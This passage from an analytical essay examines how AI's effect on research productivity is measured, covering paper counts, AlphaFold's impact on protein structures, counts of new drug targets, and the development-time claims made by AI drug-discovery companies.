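Quicker outputs are available, but each can rise without any more discovery.

| Output per scientist | What can inflate it |
|---|---|
| Papers | Faster writing, splitting one result into several papers, longer author lists |
| Citations | More papers to do the citing, fashionable topics, reviews |
| Solved protein structures | Near-identical structures submitted in bulk, easy follow-ups on known proteins |
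| Confirmed findings | Safe claims that were almost bound to hold up, lenient checks |
| Drug candidates | A lower bar for calling a molecule a candidate |

Longer author lists can inflate the number of papers per researcher, and this is the easiest distortion to overlook. If five scientists who each wrote a paper alone add one another as authors, each one's count rises from one to five, though nobody has done any more work. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors solves this. Counts of drug candidates have no such simple fix, because a company decides for itself which molecules to take forward and can raise its count by accepting weaker ones.

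### Papers and citations

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of scientists who use AI. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology and medicine. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it flagged 310,957, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

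Some of the threefold difference probably comes from the method. A scientist counts as an AI user only after publishing a paper that uses AI, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If AI appeared at random in 0.75% of papers, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers a 2% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect on output. Hao and colleagues still found a gap when they compared scientists whose early careers were similar. That comparison helps, but it doesn't account for differences that emerge later, and they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predates ChatGPT and covers older kinds of machine learning.

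Their other main finding is that AI research is narrower. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how far each batch of papers spread from its centre. Batches of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers. Because AI papers are under 1% of the total, this is a difference between two groups of papers rather than the contraction of science they describe. The measure also depends on the single paper farthest from the centre, though a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics, also shows AI research to be narrower.

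A related result may matter more for output per researcher. Papers that cite the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign of overlapping work. If two groups solve the same problem without noticing each other, each publishes a paper, but science gains only one result.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the newer tools in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then looked for the same word patterns in later ones. They treated the date of an author's first flagged paper as the date the author began using AI, and compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who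 had no flagged papers.

Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), by 52.9% on the biology site bioRxiv, and by 59.8% on the social science site SSRN. The gain on bioRxiv was greatest, at 89.3%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern suggests that AI made writing in English easier, since there is no obvious reason why faster experiments would help some researchers more than others depending on their first language.

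The quality of the additional papers is doubtful. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues warn of a flood of papers that read well but contain little. They also say they have not shown causation. Dating adoption is a particular problem because an author can be flagged as an AI user only by posting a paper, so the recorded adoption date will tend to fall in a productive spell. But their data ends in mid-2024, and the effect of today's far more capable models could be much larger.

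### Solved structures and AlphaFold

Better writing alone is less likely to raise the number of protein structures a researcher produces, because each structure requires an experiment. Solving one can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins, which makes structural biology the best place so far to look for an effect of AI on laboratory output.

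*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, followed researchers and laboratories from 2018 to early 2025. It compared changes in output between those whose work built on AlphaFold 2, judging by citations, and other structural biologists with similar publication histories, fields and locations. As a further check, it did the same for researchers who had adopted other leading methods.

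| Outcome for those building on AlphaFold 2 | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures submitted | +45% | +27% |
| First structures of a protein | +49% | +44% |
| Papers | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations received | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Citations in patents | +22.6% | +34.2% |
| Citations in clinical articles | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Scientists who took up AlphaFold were either 45% or 2.5% more productive, depending on which output you count. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson caution that they may have been more innovative or better funded to begin with. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because users of the other new methods mostly showed no such rise in structures.

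If AlphaFold made its users so much more productive, the field as a whole should have produced more structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked for this increase in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures. Teams sometimes submit hundreds of near-identical structures on one day, so they removed the duplicates, which cut the total by more than a quarter, from 234,092 to 171,605. After a few smaller exclusions, they found that researchers had submitted structures at almost the same rate before and after July 2021.

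They did find that scientists were using the predictions. In X-ray studies, the quickest way to work out a structure is to start from a similar one that someone has already solved. When no similar structure existed, just under half of teams managed to use this method before AlphaFold, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. The number of structures hardly changed, even though this step had become easier.

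The two studies can be reconciled, because even a large gain among AlphaFold users would raise the field's total output only slightly. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report that 20.5% of the structures submitted in 2024 came with papers that cite AlphaFold 2. Suppose AlphaFold accounts for the whole 45% difference in productivity among the scientists behind those structures. Without it, they would have produced about 14 structures instead of 20.5 for every 100 submitted, and the total would have been about 94. The field's output would then have risen by only about 7%. Hill and Stein's count ends in March 2024, when fewer scientists were using the tool, so the rise in their data would be smaller and easy to miss.

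It also matters which structures people solve. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those that it predicts poorly. For a protein with full, confident coverage, submissions rose by 41% and follow-ups on proteins already in the archive by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. This fits badly with the 49% increase in the table. One possible reason is that a scientist who takes on an unsolved protein has more need of AlphaFold and so is more likely to cite it, in which case the choice of protein would explain the use of AI and not the other way round. (Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about novelty, which matters mostly for finding new drug targets.)

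The evidence that any of this has reached medicine is thin. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the Innovation Growth Lab's finding that research linked to AlphaFold 2 is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. This holds for individual papers, but the researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold showed no clear gain. The Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the effect on applied outcomes "moderate and mixed". Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins without a solved structure grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins, but found no similar rise in early drug experiments. But their drug data is noisy and misses most of what companies do in private.

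### Trials in the laboratory

All these studies rely on a guess about what AI users would have done without AI. A randomised trial avoids this by giving the tool to a randomly chosen group of scientists and comparing them with the rest. A company or university could also introduce the tool to one laboratory at a time, in random order, and compare the laboratories that have it with those still waiting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a global field experiment, suggests that large randomised studies of scientists are feasible. But trials that measure the output of working life-science laboratories are hard to find.

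The closest study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help amateurs misuse biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA, with goals but no instructions. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models.

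Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the results are consistent with AI more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it by three quarters. There were some signs of a benefit in the cell-growing task, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

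Experienced scientists might gain more or less than the beginners did. They need basic instructions less, but they would be better at catching mistakes, and the models often gave the beginners the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were either very short or had ten participants at most.

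One study seemed to offer much better evidence for about six months, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says the data cannot be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, posted the paper in November 2024. It was about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. He reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. *Nature* covered the results, and economists discussed them widely.

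In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Older articles and forecasts may still cite the 44%. Before relying on a striking figure from an unnamed company, it helps to ask whether anyone other than the author has seen the data and can confirm where it came from.

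### More papers, no more findings

Measures of output per researcher can diverge widely. For example, a hypothetical research institute has 1,000 scientists and spends $200 million a year, and a highly skilled worker costs $100,000 a year. After the institute starts spending another $20 million a year on AI, papers per scientist rise by 30%, but the number of findings that outside laboratories can confirm stays the same.

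| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Effective researchers | 2,000 | 2,200 | +10% |
| Papers | 2,000 | 2,600 | +30% |
| Confirmed findings | 800 | 800 | None |
| Papers per scientist | 2.0 | 2.6 | +30% |
| Confirmed findings per scientist | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| Share of papers confirmed | 40% | 31% | −9 points |
| Confirmed findings per effective researcher | 0.40 | 0.36 | −9% |

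The institute could truthfully announce a 30% rise in output per scientist, even though its research productivity has fallen by 9%. Its readers also now have to read 3.25 papers for each finding that holds up, instead of 2.5.

A real institute would not know the fourth row of the table. It would have to pick papers at random and pay other laboratories to repeat the main experiment in each. If it checked 100 papers from before AI and 100 from after, the margin of error on the change in confirmed findings per scientist would be about plus or minus 0.30. That is too wide to be useful, because findings would have risen by only 0.24 if they had kept pace with papers. Checking 400 papers from each period would halve the margin to 0.15, enough to settle whether findings had kept pace, but it would mean repeating 800 experiments. The cost is probably a large part of why people count papers instead.

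Even so, independently confirmed findings per effective researcher is the output measure that is hardest to inflate. Faster writing, longer author lists and bigger AI budgets don't raise it. The checkers should have no stake in the result and should choose the papers at random, and a finding reported by two groups should count once. Scientists could still raise the number by sticking to safe claims. One remedy is to ask outside experts to predict each result before publication, and to give less credit for findings that nearly all of them expected.

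There seems to be no such count for biomedicine at the end of 2026, with or without AI. The closest substitute is the number of newly solved protein structures, excluding duplicates. That number had barely changed in Hill and Stein's data, which runs to early 2024.

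## Counting new drug targets

For new medicines, the most important kind of finding that laboratories confirm is that altering a certain protein, the drug's target, would help against a certain disease. A drug aimed at the wrong protein won't work, however good its chemistry is. A new target can lead to a treatment for people who have none, while a better molecule for a target that other companies already pursue mostly adds a competitor.

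A new drug for a familiar target can still be a big improvement. Zasocitinib acts on the same protein as an older psoriasis drug and cleared the skin of far more patients. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) lists other ways to get more out of a familiar target, such as making the drug easier to take, picking out the patients most likely to respond, or trying it against a second disease. But two of the most popular targets each had 208 drugs in development at the end of 2024, and another drug for either one would have to be very good to make much difference.

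### Four counts of new targets

A company that reports "new targets" may mean any of four things, and AI could change some of them years before others. The times in the table start when someone proposes the target. The last two times use the stage lengths in the pre-AI Paul model.

| Count | What adds one to it | How soon AI could change it | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed by a model | Software ranks a protein highly for a disease | Hours or days | No standard count |
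| Targets with experimental support | Altering the protein changes the disease in cells, animals or people | Months to years | No standard count |
| Targets new to the industry pipeline | A company discloses the first drug against the protein | About 4.5 years, or less if AI shortens drug design | 41 in 2025 |
| Targets of first-in-class drugs | The first drug to work in a given way goes on sale | About 13.5 years | 30 launches in 2025 |

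The number of targets a model proposes is almost worthless as a measure of progress. Software can rank all of the roughly 19,400 human protein-coding genes for any disease. Taking the top ten for each of the 17,080 diseases in the catalogue that Deep Phenotype cites would give 170,800 proposals, and taking the top twenty would double that number.

The number of targets with experimental support is much harder to inflate than the number proposed, because someone has to do the experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 proposed targets a year, and one in 50 of its scientists' ideas holds up. If one in ten of the AI's ideas holds up, testing those instead would take the laboratory from one supported target a year to five, whether the model proposed 50 targets or 50,000. A company could measure this gain by mixing the AI's proposals with its scientists' and not telling the experimenters which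 were which. Nobody seems to publish such a comparison for the whole industry, and one would need a rule for what counts as support, since an effect in a dish of cells is much weaker evidence than a human gene variant that protects people from the disease.

### Targets entering the pipeline

L.E.K., a strategy consultancy, first published its analysis in 2025. It used Pharmaprojects, a database in which the company Citeline has tracked drug development since 1980. At the start of 2025, the database held about 21,000 drugs in preclinical work or human trials. L.E.K. excluded about 11,000 that had no specific target on record. The remaining roughly 10,000 drugs formed about 13,600 drug-target pairs, because a drug with two targets counts twice.

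Thirty-seven targets, about 2% of the total, had 50 or more drugs each. Adding up L.E.K.'s figures for these targets gives 3,375 pairs, or 24.8% of all pairs. Two of the 37, EGFR (a cancer target) and the GLP-1 receptor (the target of the new obesity drugs), had 208 drugs each. Most targets (83%) had fewer than ten drugs.

L.E.K. overstates when it describes the 37 targets as accounting for a quarter of the entire pipeline, because it left out more than half of the drugs. It also excluded CD3, a protein on immune cells that many cancer drugs bind in addition to their main target. This is sensible, but CD3 would have topped the list with about 240 drugs.

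L.E.K.'s other main finding is that new targets have become rarer. It counts a target as new in the year the target first appears in the pipeline, including the preclinical stage. Citeline's own yearly count, from the same database, differs a good deal from L.E.K.'s. Citeline gives the figures up to 2024, and *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) adds 2025.

| Year | New targets, L.E.K. (approximate) | New targets, Citeline |
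|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 80 to 100 a year | 75 to 116 a year |
| 2020 | 110 | 139 |
| 2021 | 90 | 131 |
| 2022 | 60 | 94 |
| 2023 | 60 | 93 |
| 2024 | 30 | 72 |
| 2025 | Not covered | 41 |

Both counts stood at about 100 in 2019. By 2024 L.E.K.'s had fallen by 70% and Citeline's by 28%, and neither company explains the difference. The exact size of the fall therefore depends heavily on the counting rule, so the popular "from 100 to 30" needs L.E.K.'s name attached. The direction is more secure. Citeline's count has fallen five years in a row, and 41 is the lowest figure in a series that goes back to 2005. (Single years can mislead, since the same series jumped from 67 in 2010 to 179 in 2011 and fell back to 89 the year after.)

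Changes to the database probably don't explain the latest drop in new targets. Citeline rebuilt its data systems in 2024, then spent part of 2025 removing drugs that had shown no sign of activity, which helped cut the number of preclinical drugs by 14%. But removing old drugs shouldn't reduce the number of new targets, and the number of new drugs barely changed, from 4,546 in 2024 to 4,488 in 2025. There was one new target for every 63 new drugs in 2024 and one for every 109 in 2025.

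The total number of targets that companies are working on rose over the same year, from 2,093 to a record 2,117. Someone could truthfully report either that the industry is working on more targets than ever or that it is adding fewer new ones than at any time in two decades.

The count may miss some of the newest targets because companies keep them secret. Lloyd notes that how a preclinical drug works is often unknown or undisclosed, and a company with an original target has good reason not to reveal it. Citeline's figures for 2005 to 2024 are identical in its 2025 and 2026 reviews, so it doesn't appear to backdate targets to the year work on them began. Targets that are secret now would enter the count only when companies disclose them.

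Reduced funding could explain much of the decline in new targets. L.E.K.'s figures show that venture investment in young life-science companies fell from $17 billion in 2021 to $11 billion in 2024, and the number of companies receiving it fell from 684 to 304. New targets fell from about 90 to 30 over the same three years. Investors who back fewer companies may well back fewer risky ideas. L.E.K. rules out a shortage of early-stage funding because investment was only $4 billion in 2015, but that comparison leaves out the fall from the 2021 peak.

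None of this shows that AI has failed to find targets. By the Paul model's durations, a drug that entered preclinical work in 2025 had a target chosen around 2021. If AI became much better at choosing targets in 2024, the count would start to rise in 2028 or 2029, or somewhat earlier if AI also made drug design faster. Neither L.E.K. nor Citeline records which targets AI proposed, so explaining even a sharp rise would require further work.

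Most new targets are also still at an early stage. L.E.K. counted about 350 that entered the pipeline between 2020 and 2024. Around 70% were still preclinical, which leaves roughly 105 in human trials, mostly in Phase I. *Drug discovery trends*, by Lorente, Sokolov and colleagues, similarly reports about a hundred targets appearing in clinical trials for the first time, though it may cover a different period. Entering the pipeline is easy to confuse with entering trials. The website's summary of a June interview, *insitro Founder and CEO Daphne Koller at Semafor Tech* (2026), gives 100 and 30 as the yearly numbers of new mechanisms going "into the clinic", but L.E.K. counted targets entering the pipeline.

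### First-in-class launches

The last of the four counts covers launched drugs, so it is the closest to patients. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports 79 novel active substances launched worldwide in 2025, of which 30 (38%) were first-in-class.

It is hard to say whether 30 is a lot, because the earlier figures cover only the United States. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024) counted 20 first-in-class US launches in 2019, 18 in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 24 in each of the next two years. For 2024, Drug Store News reports IQVIA's finding that nearly 60% of new US launches were first-in-class. The difference between 24 in 2023 and 30 in 2025 can't be read as 25% growth, because the first is a US count and the second is a global one.

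Papapetropoulos, Topouzis and Ferdinandy (2026), in *Novel drugs approved by the EMA, the FDA and the MHRA*, found a different share for 2025, classing 54% of 46 new drugs (about 25) as first-in-class. They counted approvals by American, European and British regulators, whereas 30 of IQVIA's 79 drugs had launched only in China. None of these figures shows a clear trend, and they couldn't show much about AI yet, because the target of a typical drug launched in 2025 would have been chosen around 2012.

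A drug can also be labelled "first-in-class" without having a new target. IQVIA's list for 2023, which follows the FDA's classification, includes the lymphoma drug mosunetuzumab. It binds both CD20 and CD3, and CD20 is one of L.E.K.'s 37 crowded targets. The list also includes efanesoctocog alfa, a new version of the clotting factor that people with haemophilia A lack. Both drugs may be real advances, but neither depends on a new discovery about which protein to target. Anyone using first-in-class launches to count new targets should exclude drugs like these.

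### Has AI worked on the wrong problem?

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, argues that AI has improved the design of molecules much more than the understanding of disease. Her 2026 essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", summarised by Shaywitz (2026) in *AI in Drug R&D*, divides drug discovery into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and getting the drug to the right patients. AI's most visible progress has been in the second. Koller argues that the industry has become good at making molecules that act on a chosen target, but often chooses the wrong target. She said in the June interview that designing a molecule used to take years and now takes months or weeks, but that for most diseases "we have no idea where to intervene".

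Her first reason is that feedback on targets is slow. Chemists can quickly test whether a molecule binds to a protein, and an AI system can learn from thousands of such results, but finding out whether the protein was the right target may take a trial lasting years. Data from other species is also less useful for finding targets. Proteins fold in much the same way across species, so AlphaFold could learn from all of life, but brain diseases differ much more between species. Deep Phenotype, which insitro publishes, cites a finding that the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in patients.

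Much also remains to be measured. Switching off each of 19,400 genes in each of the 475 human cell types that one atlas identified would take about 9 million experiments. Deep Phenotype estimates that existing data falls short of this by a factor of roughly a thousand. That looks too pessimistic, because Deep Phenotype also describes a 2026 dataset from Xaira Therapeutics that covers the whole genome in 16 cell types or states. If the dataset includes nearly every gene in each of the 16, it already covers about 300,000 combinations, and the shortfall is closer to thirtyfold. Koller's point still holds, though. Many diseases involve several genes at once, and the 9 million experiments leave out pairs of genes, doses, timing and the difference between healthy and diseased cells.

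Shaywitz broadly agrees with her but adds that a full understanding of the disease isn't always necessary. A good cell model or a reliable biomarker can sometimes predict which drugs will help even when nobody knows why.

Koller has a commercial interest in this argument because insitro sells what she thinks is missing. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* promotes both her essay and the company's target-finding technology. In January, she described AI as reaching "escape velocity" in finding the causes of disease, according to the headline of insitro's *SF Healthcare Week* (2026). That claim is compatible with her argument if most companies use AI for the wrong task and hers uses it for the right one, but she benefits from both.

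People who use AI to find targets mostly accept that biology is the bottleneck, but they argue that AI can help with it. insitro grew billions of motor neurons, the cells that die in ALS, and used AI to work out what separates healthy ones from diseased ones and how to push diseased ones back towards health. Greka argues that an AI that could predict how human cells respond to any disease-causing change would greatly speed up the search for targets.

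Another reply is that better molecule design can produce new targets. In *How a Google DeepMind Spin-Off Hunts Hidden Drug Targets*, an interview about the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, Stecuła points out that biologists already link many proteins to diseases but can't find a place on them for a drug to bind. Software that finds a binding site makes the protein usable as a target. The first drug against it would add one to L.E.K.'s count, even if biologists had known for decades that the protein mattered. This is a good objection to treating designing molecules and finding targets as separate problems, though it applies only to diseases whose target proteins are already known.

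Companies' use of AI fits Koller's description. The molecules that AI designed in IQVIA's verified programmes were typically for known targets. Fewer programmes used AI to help find the target, and only a handful used it for both target and molecule. BCG's earlier study likewise found only 24 drugs with AI-discovered targets. These figures show where companies have applied AI, but there are too few results in patients to tell whether it can find good targets. Verge's AI-chosen target for ALS failed, while rentosertib's target, TNIK, has so far produced an encouraging result in one small trial.

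### Is TNIK a new target?

TNIK is the best-known drug target credited to AI. Whether it counts as new depends on whether a target must be new to all of medicine or only to one disease. Cancer researchers already knew of TNIK, but it seems to have been new as a target for lung scarring. The evidence for that is a lead investigator's word, and Insilico's software may have picked up hints in the papers and grant records it searched. Combining scattered hints would still be useful, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a cause nobody had suspected.

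L.E.K. counts a target as new if the protein has not appeared in the pipeline before, regardless of the disease. If a company had already disclosed a TNIK drug for cancer, rentosertib would add nothing to the count, however original the idea of targeting TNIK to treat lung scarring was. It would add one only if no company had disclosed a TNIK drug for any disease. In either case, regulators will probably call rentosertib first-in-class if it becomes the first TNIK drug on the market.

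An outside group could settle most of this by searching papers, patents, grants and trial registries from before the date of the software's prediction. The group would have to decide in advance how much earlier evidence would stop a target from counting as new. An experiment on scarred lung tissue should be enough, but a line in a table of 500 genes probably shouldn't. Insilico could help by publishing the software's original ranking with its date. TNIK ranked first, but laboratory results for the next twenty proteins as well would be better evidence about the software than TNIK alone.

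## Measuring development time

Insilico's work on TNIK also produced the best-known claim that AI makes drug discovery faster. The company says it took 18 months to go from looking for a target to naming a candidate, now called rentosertib. But Phase III won't show whether the drug works until more than ten years after the project began. The two figures are compatible because they measure the time to different events, so anyone quoting a development time should say where it starts and ends.

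### Start and end points

Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*. Counting back 18 months puts the project's start around August 2019. The table compares rentosertib's progress since then with the pre-AI Paul model.

| Milestone | Rentosertib, months from start | Paul model, months from start | Months ahead |
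|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| First human trial | 30 | 66 | 36 |
| Start of Phase II | 46 | 84 | 38 |
| Start of Phase III | 85 | 114 | 29 |
| Main Phase III results | 122 (planned) | 144 | 22 |

Rentosertib reached the candidate stage three times as fast as the model. If Phase III keeps to schedule, the drug will be only about 1.2 times as fast by the time of the main results. It kept its lead of about three years until Phase II began, then lost nine months of it, mainly because 25 months passed between the end of Phase IIa and the first dose in Phase III. It will probably lose another seven months during Phase III. (The comparison is slightly unfair to Insilico, whose 18 months include finding the target. The model's clock starts after that.)

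Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told the investment bank TD Cowen (2025) that an earlier project had taken even less time, designing and making six molecules for a given target in 46 days. Four of them worked, and one was tested in mice. Chemists objected that the target was not new and that the molecule resembled existing ones. Even without those objections, a molecule that has reached mouse testing still needs much more work before it becomes a candidate.

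Measured development time depends just as much on the starting point. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024) puts the median for new US drugs at between 11 and 16 years over the decade to 2023, counting from the first patent filing or human trial to launch. IQVIA, whose research institute Aitken runs, gives a median of 10 years for 2025, but counts from the start of Phase I to approval. Aitken also found that development was typically one to two years shorter for drugs on expedited regulatory routes, so an AI drug on one of these routes should be compared with other expedited drugs, not with an average that includes slower routes.

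### Time to candidate

The most common claim is that AI shortens the time from project start to drug candidate to 12–18 months, from the usual 2.5–4 years. This claim comes mostly from Insilico Medicine, whose scientists gave an average of 13 months on Springer Nature Communities. Fierce Biotech reported that this average covered 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024. Insilico has since raised the count to 31 and given the time as roughly 12–18 months. Recursion makes similar claims, but it doesn't always measure from the same starting point.

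| Company and programmes | Where the clock starts | Months to candidate | Comparison given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico, 22 candidates | Project start | 13 on average | 2.5 to 4 years |
| Insilico, fastest of the 22 | Project start | 9 | "Multiple years" |
| Recursion, company average | Target identification | About 17 | 42 months |
| Recursion, REC-1245 | Biological discovery | 18 | "More than twice as fast" as average |
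| Recursion, REC-7735 | First novel hit | 10 | None |

Recursion's reported time for REC-7735 is nearly as short as Insilico's for its fastest programme, but Recursion counted from the first hit, which comes a year into the Paul model. For REC-1245, Recursion counted from the biological discovery, which comes much earlier, so the 18 months for that drug may well be the more impressive result.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. Insilico's 13 months is 2.3 times as fast as 2.5 years and 3.7 times as fast as 4 years. In the TD Cowen interview, Zhavoronkov said a new target usually takes about four and a half years, a figure Insilico has also used elsewhere and one that matches the Paul model's 54 months. By that baseline, the company would be 4.2 times as fast. But it is a poor comparison for the whole set of 22, because some of the targets were only "moderately novel",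 including the one behind the nine-month record, and Zhavoronkov says that less novel projects go faster.

Recursion's baseline may instead be too short. GeneOnline gives the industry average from target identification to candidate as 42 months. In the Paul model, 42 months is the time from hit to candidate, and starting from the target adds another year. If Recursion's baseline comes from that model, the company has understated its advantage.

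These companies are plausibly faster, because good predictions let chemists make and test fewer molecules. Insilico reports making about 70 molecules per programme. Recursion reports about 330, against 5,000 or more in the industry. These are the companies' own figures, but a count of molecules is harder to adjust than a start date. It seems believable that a company built around AI could reach a candidate two or three times as fast as usual, though confirming this would take an outside audit.

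Better software may not shorten this stage much further. Zhavoronkov says computation takes three weeks or less of an 18-month project, so eliminating it would save at most about 4% of the time. Even if AI could identify a target and design a molecule within a day, he would expect making and testing molecules to take another nine months. The formal safety studies that follow take 9 to 12 months, and he says AI saves little time there. He estimates that going from scratch to Phase II takes at least five years.

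Finding a candidate quickly is also less valuable if the candidate then waits to be developed further. Fierce Biotech reported that regulators had cleared 10 of Insilico's molecules for human trials when the company had 22 candidates. Insilico has since reached 31 candidates and says that "over 10" have been cleared. Some of the newer candidates will still be in safety studies, but Zhavoronkov also says that the company had to slow down after naming nine candidates in 2022 because it lacked the money to advance them all. Insilico reports a 100% success rate in moving candidates into the safety studies, but this excludes programmes it stopped for "strategic reasons", a term that could include almost any reason for stopping.

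### Why finished projects look fast

An average based only on finished projects is biased towards fast ones. If ten projects start on the same day and take one year, two years, and so on up to ten, the true average is 5.5 years. After four years, only the four fastest have finished, and their average is 2.5 years. A company could accurately report that figure and appear more than twice as fast as it is.

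Survival analysis corrects this by including the unfinished projects. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. At each age, you take the projects that were still running and work out what share of them did not finish. Multiplying these shares together gives the share of all projects that last longer than that age. For the ten projects after four years, this is

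9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 60%.

Forty percent of projects finish within four years, so the median is longer than four years. The method can't yet recover the true average of 5.5 years, because the data end at year four. But even if all six remaining projects finished the day after that, the average would be 3.4 years, well above the company's published figure of 2.5.

With only one batch of projects, you could get the 60% by simple counting. Survival analysis becomes more useful when projects start at different times, as they do in a growing company. Suppose the company starts a second batch of ten projects two years after the first, with the same range of durations. At year four, two of the new projects have finished, after one and two years. The average for finished projects drops from 2.5 to about 2.2 years, so the company seems to have sped up when all it did was grow. Survival analysis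 gives the same answer as before:

| Age of project, in years | Still running just before this age | Finish at this age | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 60% |

The number still running falls from 18 to 8 because two projects finish and the other eight in the new batch are only two years old. Those eight count for the two years they have been observed, then leave the calculation.

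Abandoned projects are harder to deal with. Treating them like the eight young projects assumes that they would have finished at the usual pace, which is unlikely if the company dropped them because they were going badly. A simpler and less misleading measure is the share of projects that reached a candidate within, say, 18 months of starting. The total should include abandoned projects but leave out any project started less than 18 months ago, which can be added in a later count.

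This bias probably affects Insilico's average less than it does the average in the example. Insilico's 22 candidates span about four years, so a project that started in 2021 and took 30 months would have had time to finish and appear in the record. Yet Zhavoronkov gives the longest time as 18 months. Either very few projects took longer, or the company dropped the slow ones. To tell which, you would need the start date of every project, including those that never produced a candidate. Insilico has been more open than most of its competitors, and publishing those dates would make its claim much stronger.

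### Why trials are taking longer

None of these gains appear in the figures for human trials. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports a median clinical development time of 10 years in 2025, equal to the longest in the past decade. The table compares two editions of IQVIA's annual report. The older figures come from Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, and the newer ones from *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials.

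| Measure and edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I start to approval, 2025 edition | 10.1 years | – | 9.3 years | – |
| Phase I start to approval, 2026 edition | 10 years | 9.7 years | 8.9 years | 10 years |
| Time to enrol a trial's patients, 2025 edition | – | 16.2 months | 15.9 months | – |
| Time to enrol a trial's patients, 2026 edition | – | – | 14.9 months | 16.3 months |

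The figures for 2024 differ between editions, by nearly five months for total duration and by one month for enrolment. The rise to 10 years in 2025 is 1.1 years using the newer edition's 2024 figure, but only 0.7 years using the older edition's. It's safer to compare years within a single edition, though the next one may revise the 2025 figure as well.

One cause of the increase is that trials took longer to enrol patients, partly because the mix of trials changed. Cancer trials enrol slowly, and more of them now test complicated treatments that only specialised hospitals can give. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) reports that enrolment in cancer trials got slightly faster in 2025. But cancer trials made up a larger share of the trials that completed enrolment, which outweighed the improvement.

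In a made-up example, cancer trials take 24 months to enrol and others take 12. If 30% of trials are for cancer, the average is 15.6 months. If cancer enrolment speeds up to 23 months but the share of cancer trials rises to 50%, the average rises to 17.5 months, even though no type of trial has become slower. Even if AI sped up enrolment for every disease, the industry's average could still rise, so you would have to compare trials for the same disease and phase to detect an effect.

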